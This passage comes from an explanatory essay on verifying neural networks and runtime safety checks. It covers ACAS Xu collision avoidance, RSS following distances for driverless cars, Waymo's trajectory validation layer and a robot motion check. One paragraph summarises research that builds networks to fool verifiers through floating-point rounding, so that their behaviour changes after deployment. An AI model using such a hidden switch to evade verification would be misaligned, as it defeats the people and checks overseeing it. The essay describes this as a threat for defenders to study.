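It chooses among five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. A strong turn takes a minute to reverse the aircraft's direction.

The designers trained 45 separate networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to vertical conflict. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores every advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers, which is tiny by current standards but far too large for anyone to follow by hand.

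Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so no number of simulations can rule out a wrong advisory between two tested points.

### Turning a rule into a search for an exception

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that can check a rule for every point in a region of inputs. Suppose the rule is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex searches that region for an exception, meaning an input for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score and is therefore the network's output.

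Most of this search is a problem in linear equations and inequalities. The region is a set of ranges, such as a distance between 457 and 549 m. Each neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. An exception requires one score to be no greater than each of the other four. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can determine whether a set of linear conditions has a solution. Any solution is a specific input that breaks the rule. If there is none, the rule holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

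The difficulty lies in what each hidden neuron does next. It applies a function called a ReLU, which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

This function consists of two linear pieces rather than one. Either the neuron is active, with z ≥ 0 and output z, or it is inactive, with z ≤ 0 and output 0. A solver could split the problem into cases and treat each as linear, but 300 neurons would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Reluplex is practical because it splits as few neurons as it can.

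### Two neurons by hand

The paper demonstrates the algorithm on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Let x be the intruder's sideways position in kilometres, negative to the left and positive to the right. The output y is its sideways distance. The rule to prove is that y stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1, so an exception is an x in that range with y ≥ 1.5.

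Simple bounds come first. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. That does not settle the matter, because it adds the first neuron's maximum, at x = 1, to the second neuron's maximum, at x = −1, and x cannot have both values. The solver therefore splits on the first neuron:

- If it is active, x ≥ 0 and it outputs x. The second neuron's sum, −x, cannot be positive, so that neuron outputs 0. Then y = x, which is at most 1.
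- If it is inactive, x ≤ 0 and it outputs 0. The second neuron outputs −x. Then y = −x, which is again at most 1.

Neither case reaches 1.5, so the rule holds. One split fixed both neurons, leaving two cases to check instead of four. If the rule had required y to stay below 0.5, the active case would have included a counterexample, such as x = 0.7.

Reluplex can often finish without splitting any neuron. Katz and colleagues ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The algorithm starts with every variable at zero, then raises y to 0.5 to bring it into range. To keep the sum correct, the first neuron must now output 0.5, although its input is still 0. Reluplex temporarily allows this violation of the ReLU rule, then repairs it by raising the neuron's input to 0.5, which makes x = 0.5. The second neuron then receives −0.5 and outputs 0, so all the constraints hold and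 the search ends. In the ACAS Xu experiments, the algorithm split a neuron only after five such repairs to it, and splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues tested ten rules, some on most of the 45 networks and some on only one. The table gives the total computing time for each rule.

| Rule | Networks | Result | Hours |
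|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
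| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
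| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex was a large advance over general-purpose solvers. On eight simpler problems about two of the networks, those solvers, with a four-hour limit, solved at most three, while Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The table also shows how quickly running time grows with the size of the region. Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. For one input, proving that they could not took six seconds when each value could vary by 0.01, and four hours when it could vary by 0.1.

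Checking rule 8 exposed a real fault, an input for which the network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of rule 2 turned out to be acceptable because the rule was wrong and the networks were behaving as their designers intended. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

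### Working back from a collision

Each of these rules is an open-loop property, meaning that it concerns a single run of a single network. In flight, the system runs in a closed loop. The advisory turns the aircraft, the turn changes the distance and angles, and a second later a network uses the new values to issue the next advisory. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a minute or more of these cycles.

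Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop was safe. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 18.5 km apart, where the system is inactive. It ends in a near-collision if they come within 500 feet (about 150 m) of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

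Searching forward from every possible starting position would take too long, so Bak and Tran searched backward from the near-collisions. They first rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to a network. All states in one cell of the grid then give the same advisory, and a single run of the network covers them all. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into small sets. With a coarse grid there were 1,267,200 of them.
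2. For each set and the turn that led to it, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. For a fixed rate of turn, this calculation is exact.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states and discard every state in which they would have issued a different advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that set of near-collisions. If the search gets back to more than 18.5 km, it has found an encounter that does.
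5. Replay that encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft no longer come too close, make the grid finer and search again.

The search usually found a near-collision within a minute, and the original networks produced it too. In one case, a slow aircraft started to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but it was already too late. Extending the system's range might have prevented that. Bak and Tran were more worried by a case in which an aircraft flying at 35 m/s was already moving away from the path of an intruder coming up behind it at 335 m/s. With the two still 16.6 km apart, the network advised a weak right turn. Over the next 54 seconds, the system turned the aircraft through almost 90 degrees and back into the intruder's path, until they were 77 m apart. The starting positions and speeds in the paper imply that they would have missed each other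 by about 1.3 km if the aircraft had flown straight.

A third encounter, lasting 159 seconds, points to a fault in how the networks receive their inputs. An intruder directly behind the aircraft is at 180 degrees, which is the same direction as −180 degrees. As the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, the input jumped from one value to the other and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near-collision a few seconds later.

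Bak and Tran also proved that the system with rounded inputs is safe for every intruder speed in the permitted range if the aircraft itself flies at between 305 and 366 m/s. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to the original networks, so an aircraft would also need to use the rounding step. The proof also checks the separation only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at these speeds can close by more than 600 m in that time, twice the width of the danger zone, so a near-collision could happen between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

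Simulation would have shown that something was wrong, but little more. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. The aircraft never flew faster than 138 m/s in these near-collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 269 m/s. When the vertical separation was shrinking, only about one batch in 14 would contain a near-collision.

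### Why the proofs did not exclude this

The networks that failed in 2022 were the ones Katz and colleagues had studied, but the 2017 proofs were all correct. Two of the rules show how both results can be true.

Rule 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It applies at distances of 457 to 549 m and speeds of at least 299 and 293 m/s, so the aircraft will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft about 7 m sideways. If the two are at the same altitude, they will pass well within 150 m of each other whatever the network advises. The rule therefore checks that the network detects the danger when it is already too late for an advisory to prevent it.

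Rule 6 comes closer to the case in which the system caused the near-collision. Its summary requires "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far enough away, and Reluplex proved the rule for the network that was active when the first unnecessary turn began. The distance, direction and speeds at that moment were all within the ranges of the proof, but the intruder's heading was not. The formal rule covers only intruders flying within 0.3 degrees of the direction opposite to the aircraft's, while this one was flying in roughly the same direction as the aircraft. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought that the proof excluded that turn.

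Wider regions would have caught this error, but no set of rules about single advisories could prove that the aircraft never collide. Such a proof needs equations for how the aircraft move and must follow the advisories from one second to the next, because a weak right turn can be reasonable at each moment and still lead to a collision after a minute. Katz and colleagues had not claimed to show that following the advisories avoids collisions, and they named this as a goal for later work.

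### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most proofs about neural networks treat every value as an exact real number. But computers store values as floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. As a result, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1.

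Rounding can affect the verifier as well as the network. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated when the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increased confidence without guaranteeing a correct answer.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the problem occurs in practice. They took a trained network that a verifier had declared robust and searched efficiently for inputs that proved the verifier wrong. They also built networks to make another kind of verifier give wrong answers.

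Later verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that they still bound the output the network would have in exact arithmetic. The deployed network computes something slightly different, which can depend on the precision of the hardware and the order in which it adds numbers. Szász and colleagues exploited this difference to build networks that fooled every verifier they tested. In such a network, a sum like the one above, which is 0 on one machine and 1 on another, can turn on different behaviour after deployment.

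Someone has to build such a switch on purpose, so the attack matters most when a network comes from a supplier that the buyer doesn't trust. For an ordinary network, rounding mainly matters when two scores are almost equal, and a proof that one score exceeds another by a clear margin gives some protection. Bak and Tran's method largely avoids the issue because it runs the networks instead of reasoning about their arithmetic, but the aircraft would have to compute the same way as the machine that did the checking.

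### What verifiers can do now

The proofs of 2017 are now routine. Developers of verifiers compare their tools at an annual competition, which had 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 30 in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The rule being checked holds in 139 of the problems and fails in 47. The problems include the five that Reluplex could not answer. For rule 1, which took Reluplex an average of 2.7 hours per network, the three tools needed between one and six seconds.

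The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, works much like the two-neuron example. It calculates bounds on the outputs, and where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. A graphics processor handles many of these cases at once. The tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. Another tool came close behind with 3,108. A team including Bak had created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

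The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, says little about how hard the network is to verify:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
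| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45, all violations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 of 200 (next best tool: 123) |

For the image classifiers, the rule is usually that a slight change to the pixels of one picture must not change its label. A proof then covers only a tiny region around that picture. When the region is small enough, most neurons stay active or stay inactive throughout it and need no splitting. This helps explain how a tool can handle a network as large as VGG-16. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers, and no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range.

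ACT's perfect score on the transformers calls for some caution because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had left out those for which it could find a violation. A faulty tool that always answered "the rule holds" could also have scored 200. The organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on other problems. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one answer rejected. Verifiers are complicated programs with bugs of their own, and the organisers want each tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

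Rounding also makes the tools' results harder to judge. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that a borderline case might give a different result on another system.

The safety certificates in the table come closest to what Bak and Tran wanted. Developers of these certificates build the equations of motion and the controller into the network under test, so that a verifier can prove forward invariance over the whole range of states. This makes closed-loop proofs possible, but the tasks have only two to six state variables and the networks are smaller than those of ACAS Xu.

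Proofs like this are still far from possible for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to show that GPT-2 would still predict the same next token, or piece of text, after a tiny change to the numbers that represent the prompt. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The method succeeded for 40% of 50 samples. Even these results are weaker than proofs, because they rely on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, some of the certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no errors in 450 tests. Each certificate also covers only one token. An answer may contain thousands of tokens, and each becomes part of the input for the next, so a guarantee about the whole answer would again have to cover the closed loop.

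## Safe-distance rules and trajectory checks in driverless cars

Bak and Tran's proof assumed that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. That assumption doesn't hold for vehicles on a road, where drivers brake, swerve and pull out. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua instead assumed limits on how badly other drivers would behave and proved what a car can guarantee within those limits. They worked at Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology division, and named their method Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, checks its cars' planned movements with its own system but has published much less about it.

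Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof of safety because demonstrating it through driving alone would take too long. They estimated the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver at one in a million per hour and thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that would take at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and the driving would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

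### The minimum following distance

Suppose a driverless car follows another car in a single lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car keeps speeding up for its whole response time. The calculation uses these quantities:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time
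- b_r, the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards
- b_f, the hardest braking expected of the front car

Before it brakes, the rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Like the cart, it then needs the square of that speed divided by twice its braking rate to stop. The front car also moves forward while it brakes, so its stopping distance comes off the total:

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)}.

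The table shows this calculation for two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² by the front car.

| Part of the distance | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at 20 m/s during the response time | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Extra travel from speeding up | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Braking from 21 m/s to a stop | 55.1 m | 36.75 m |
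| Front car's stopping distance | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |

At 20 m/s, a gap of 40.4 m is about two seconds, close to the rule of thumb that many human drivers learn. Assuming stronger brakes cuts the gap almost in half for the same road and traffic. If the car keeps a gap of only 22.0 m but can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it hits the stopped car ahead at 12.1 m/s, or 44 km/h. The response time matters less here, since shortening it from 0.5 to 0.3 s would reduce the 40.4 m gap by about 6 m.

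The formula compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough if the front car brakes harder than the rear one, as the proof assumes, because once their speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped, so the final gap is the smallest. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car partway through the stop, even if its calculated stopping point is safely behind.

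If the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the gap shrinks by 0.75 m during the response time and by another 1.1 m before the rear car has slowed to the front car's speed, so the cars collide unless they start at least 1.9 m apart. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover such cases.

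### What counts as causing a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise that a car obeying the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) will never cause a crash. It could still be in one, because a car with traffic on every side can't stop another from swerving into it, and the only way to avoid ever being surrounded is not to drive.

The rules formalise five principles: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. A situation becomes dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Each car must then make a "proper response". If the lengthwise gap became unsafe after the sideways gap, the rear car must keep its acceleration within the limit *a* during the response time, then brake at a rate of at least *b_r* until the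 gap is safe again. A car is responsible for a crash if it did not make its proper response.

The proof for a single lane starts from a safe gap. The car begins its proper response as soon as the gap becomes unsafe, and the formula ensures that it can complete that response without a collision. Either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. This is forward invariance again, but it now depends on what another driver does. If all road users made their proper responses, there would be no collisions. *Vision Zero*, a follow-up paper from 2019, extends the method to systems that help human drivers brake. Its guarantee is also for roads on which everyone complies.

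Two cases show how narrow this meaning of "cause" is. In one, a pedestrian facing a red light steps onto a crossing when an approaching car is already too close to stop. Under RSS, the car was allowed to approach at normal speed and is not responsible for hitting the pedestrian. In the other, a car follows another at the required distance. The car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind, with no room to swerve, hits that vehicle. The car behind was allowed to assume that the driver ahead was also keeping a safe distance. That driver broke the rules but was not in the collision, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that nobody is clearly responsible.

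Most people want driverless cars to avoid killing anyone, which is a stronger requirement than being blameless. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) lets a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle won't dash into its path. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that nobody could drive without assumptions like these. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, before allowing for any response time. Without such assumptions, it would have to stay at least that far behind every vehicle in case a stationary object was hidden ahead of that vehicle. People often drive much closer than that. The fifth principle of RSS obliges a car to make up for other people's mistakes when it can. Mobileye says this may include crossing a lane line to avoid an obstacle.

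Koopman and colleagues agree that treating every parked car as if it hid a child would bring traffic to a standstill. They would vary the assumption with the circumstances, so that a car slows down when children are nearby and almost stops when a ball rolls into the street. That would protect more people than one fixed assumption, but it relies on the car detecting the children or the ball.

### Brakes, ice and slopes

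The proof also fails if the front car brakes harder than b_f. In the first example, if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that left 40.4 m and brakes at 4 m/s² hits it at 6.3 m/s. Designers can protect against this by raising b_f, but the rear car must then leave a larger gap. If b_f has no limit, the rear car must treat the front car as already stopped, and the minimum gap grows to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values because the values determine what drivers may expect of each other. They could differ between dry, wet and icy roads.

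Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why a car might not have the right braking values for a safe-distance rule. The driver ahead may have fitted better tyres. The car's own brakes may be hot or wet, a downhill slope reduces its braking, and a bend uses up some of its tyres' grip. Two cars on the same snowy road can have different grip if one runs in cleared tracks and the other on ice beside them.

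In the study's calculations, two cars travelling at 25 m/s need a gap of about 40 m when both brake well, but 727 m when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. A single worst-case distance for all roads would therefore make the car useless. The proposed solution is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph or a hill that may have ice patches, and to prove safety separately for each. The uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly recognised which region it is in. Intel funded the study and employed Weast, one of its authors, so the list of weaknesses did not come from a rival.

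### From a formula to a runtime check

The proof is now well supported for the simplest case. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a version of the lengthwise proof checked in KeYmaera X, a computer program for proving properties of moving systems. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) raises a different objection, that RSS expresses motion in equations but doesn't state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. The paper proposes a logic of obligations and permissions to fix this.

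A larger difficulty is covering every traffic situation. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that each rule applies to one kind of situation, such as following a car or crossing a junction, and that the number of situations is huge. It is also very hard to prove that a complex, partly learned driving system always obeys the rules.

A runtime check avoids that second problem. In the design studied in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), a simpler controller takes over from the unverified driving system when the RSS condition fails and carries out the proper response, much as Auto GCAS takes over from a pilot. Like the cart's check, this one can report the margin that triggered it. But Hasuo acknowledges that where no rule covers the situation, the unverified system has to handle it as well as it can.

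Hasuo also describes using RSS to score how safely a car drove and to decide who was liable for a crash, since a company could show that its car had followed the rules. The values of b_r and b_f could then affect who pays for a crash as well as how closely cars follow each other. Weast presented RSS at NIST, the US standards institute, as a benchmark for regulators. Supporters also promoted it in several standards efforts, most notably IEEE 2846, which covers the assumptions that safety models make about other road users.

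### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes how the company's cars plan their movements. An AI model combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The model identifies objects and road features, predicts what other road users will do and generates planned paths, or trajectories, for the car. A "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" then verifies these trajectories.

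In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* added that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". If a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". The layer is itself "AI-based" and uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

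The layer is a runtime check, but nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of it is a hard constraint in the RSS sense. Anyone can recalculate an RSS distance, but if a neural network judges whether a trajectory breaks a limit, it may sometimes be wrong even if the limit is fixed. Waymo may have little choice about using AI for traffic laws, because no simple formula can determine whether a police officer's hand signal means stop or go. Guaranteeing such a judgement would require verifying the network, as with ACAS Xu, but on camera, radar and lidar data instead of five numbers.

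Neither post gives the limits or the assumed braking rates, or says which checks use equations and which use learned models. Waymo also offers no proof, and it doesn't say how often the layer rejects a trajectory, what the car does next, or how often the layer passes an unsafe trajectory or rejects a safe one.

The August post is partly an argument against "pure end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks that they say can reason like humans. Their appeal is that better models and more data might replace years of engineering. Waymo accepts part of this case. It found that a large set of specialised modules became impossible to maintain, and it prefers its system to learn what matters from data rather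 than rely on "brittle human priors". It also trains its own model end to end.

Unlike these companies' models, Waymo's also produces a list of objects and road features, which the company says makes it possible to check trajectories while driving. A network that produces only steering commands provides much less information for a check to use. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, but neither the interview nor the posts include test results. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's head start, and considers the debate unsettled. An end-to-end developer could also add a separate check, as long as the network outputs a planned path and another system measures the surroundings.

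### When planner and checker share a mistake

A check is most useful when it does not fail at the same times as the planner. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 hours and a checker misses one in 1,000 of these. If the failures are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through once in 10 million hours. But suppose a tenth of the planner's dangerous proposals come from wrong information about the road that the checker also uses. The checker passes all of these, so a dangerous trajectory gets through about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

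Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single fault defeats both safeguards. The robot with the shifted camera had this problem. On a road, a perception system might mistake a trailer for an overhead sign. The planner would drive on, and the checker would measure the distance to the next vehicle beyond the trailer and classify it as safe.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that parts of a system can make the same errors when they share training data or internal representations. At Waymo, the component that generates trajectories also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies mainly on these signals, it could easily miss an object that the component missed. A layer that measured obstacles directly from the lidar would catch some of these errors, but Waymo doesn't say how independent its layer is. The company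 also bases its simulator and its "Critic", which looks for bad driving, on the same underlying model, so testing might miss the same errors.

Independence is also essential to the way Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors. They propose three sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each makes a given type of mistake with probability p, the chance that the majority misses a danger or reports a false one is at most

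6cp²,

where c is 1 if the errors are independent and larger if they tend to occur together. With p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 1, the bound is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target of one in a billion. Engineers could then test each system on about 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the errors are close to independent because the sensors fail for different reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects affect radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that are not there.

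Still, the result is very sensitive to c. If one in ten of a system's misses coincides with a miss by another, c is 10,000. The bound for missed dangers alone, 3cp², is then 3 in a million, or 3,000 times the target. Testing the systems separately would not measure c, because it depends on how often they fail together. Without other evidence, measuring such rare joint failures would take the billion hours of driving that the scheme was meant to avoid.

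### What crash rates can show

Crash statistics include the effects of shared errors because they measure how the whole car performs on real roads. In December 2025, after its cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, Waymo reported that they had cut serious-injury crashes more than tenfold relative to human drivers. The August post puts the total at more than 200 million miles but gives no new crash rate.

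Waymo's December post does not give the number of crashes, a margin of error or details of the human drivers used for comparison. The margin could be wide, because serious crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 20 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo had two, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's expected number of crashes would run from 0.24 to 7.2. The true reduction could then be anywhere from just under threefold to more than eightyfold. Even the low end would be a large improvement. Waymo operates only in certain cities, so a fair comparison would also need human drivers on similar roads.

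Two hundred million miles is still not much for estimating the rate of fatal crashes. Driving that far at 30 mph takes 6.7 million hours. Even with no fatal crashes, the 3/n rule of thumb would give an upper bound of 4.5 fatal crashes per 10 million hours, which is 450 times the target of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Waymo has also changed its software repeatedly over those miles, so the total covers a series of versions, and a recent update may be safer or less safe than the average.

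A crash rate also cannot show how much the validation layer contributes, because it also reflects the sensors, the maps, the planner, the choice of roads and the absence of drunk driving. An excellent planner that the layer almost never corrects could have the same crash rate as a poor planner that the layer corrects every hour. Waymo could measure the layer's contribution by recording each trajectory it rejects and simulating what would have happened if the car had followed it. Its posts report no such comparison. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that no single measure can establish safety and lists twelve criteria that the company uses together.

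### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around such a bus. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

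*US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports a software defect that could make a Waymo car pass a stopped school bus after slowing down or stopping. Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March 2026.

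The violations continued after the update, but the update could have helped even if most of them came after it. NHTSA has not published the total. If there had been two incidents a month for five months before the update and one a month for eleven months after it, most would have come after the update although the monthly rate had halved. The number of cars on the road would also matter.

The case is a useful test of coverage because a car can illegally pass a stopped school bus while driving slowly, leaving plenty of room and staying within every physical limit. Only a check of traffic laws would catch the violation, and only if the car's software detected the lights or the stop arm and correctly determined that the law applied.

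NHTSA has not yet determined the causes. The perception system may have missed the signals, the planner may have treated the bus as an ordinary parked vehicle, or a person assisting the car remotely may have given it the wrong advice. The validation layer may have lacked the rule or misjudged the situation. The cars carried out illegal trajectories, so if the layer was already checking traffic laws at the time, in the way Waymo described in August 2026, it did not reliably enforce this one.

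Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem either. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The problem came to light through a video and schools' counts of the violations.

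## Rejecting physically impossible robot actions before they are carried out

Unlike Waymo, *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) gives the full equations for its runtime check, which is designed for robots. The check sits between a learned model that proposes the robot's next movements and the controller that would carry them out. The learned model is often a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes certain actions. Such a model can be accurate on average and still make individual predictions that no motor could achieve. Planning can make this worse. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of world models that a planner searching for the best predicted outcome may favour actions whose results the model overestimates.

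In Or's definition, a predicted motion is physically admissible if some permitted control signal could have produced all of it. A permitted signal stays within the limits on how strongly the machine's motors can push and how quickly that push can change. The check only passes or rejects a proposed motion, unlike the F-16's filter, which repairs it. After a rejection, the system can return the proposal to the planner or switch to a fallback controller.

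### Three positions and a limit

Suppose a robot's hand can accelerate at no more than 5 m/s², and a model predicts the hand's position every 0.1 s. Dividing each change in position by 0.1 s gives its speed, and dividing each change in speed by 0.1 s gives its acceleration.

| Predicted positions | Speeds | Acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.10, 0.30 m | 1.0, then 2.0 m/s | 10 m/s² | Rejected |
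| 0, 0.10, 0.22 m | 1.0, then 1.2 m/s | 2 m/s² | Passed |

The acceleration averaged 10 m/s² over the two steps, so it must have reached at least that value at some moment, which no permitted push could have caused.

The other motion passes even if the robot is pushing the wrong object, because the calculation uses only the hand's positions. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for an action to be any good.

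### Four conditions and one score

Limiting acceleration is one case of a condition that Or calls bounded growth, which limits how fast the predicted state can change, how fast that rate can change, and so on. For each of these rates, Or squares the values, adds them up over the motion and multiplies the sum by the time step. The rejected motion gives 10² × 0.1 = 10, which is 4 times the limit of 5² × 0.1 = 2.5. The motion that passed gives 0.16 times the limit.

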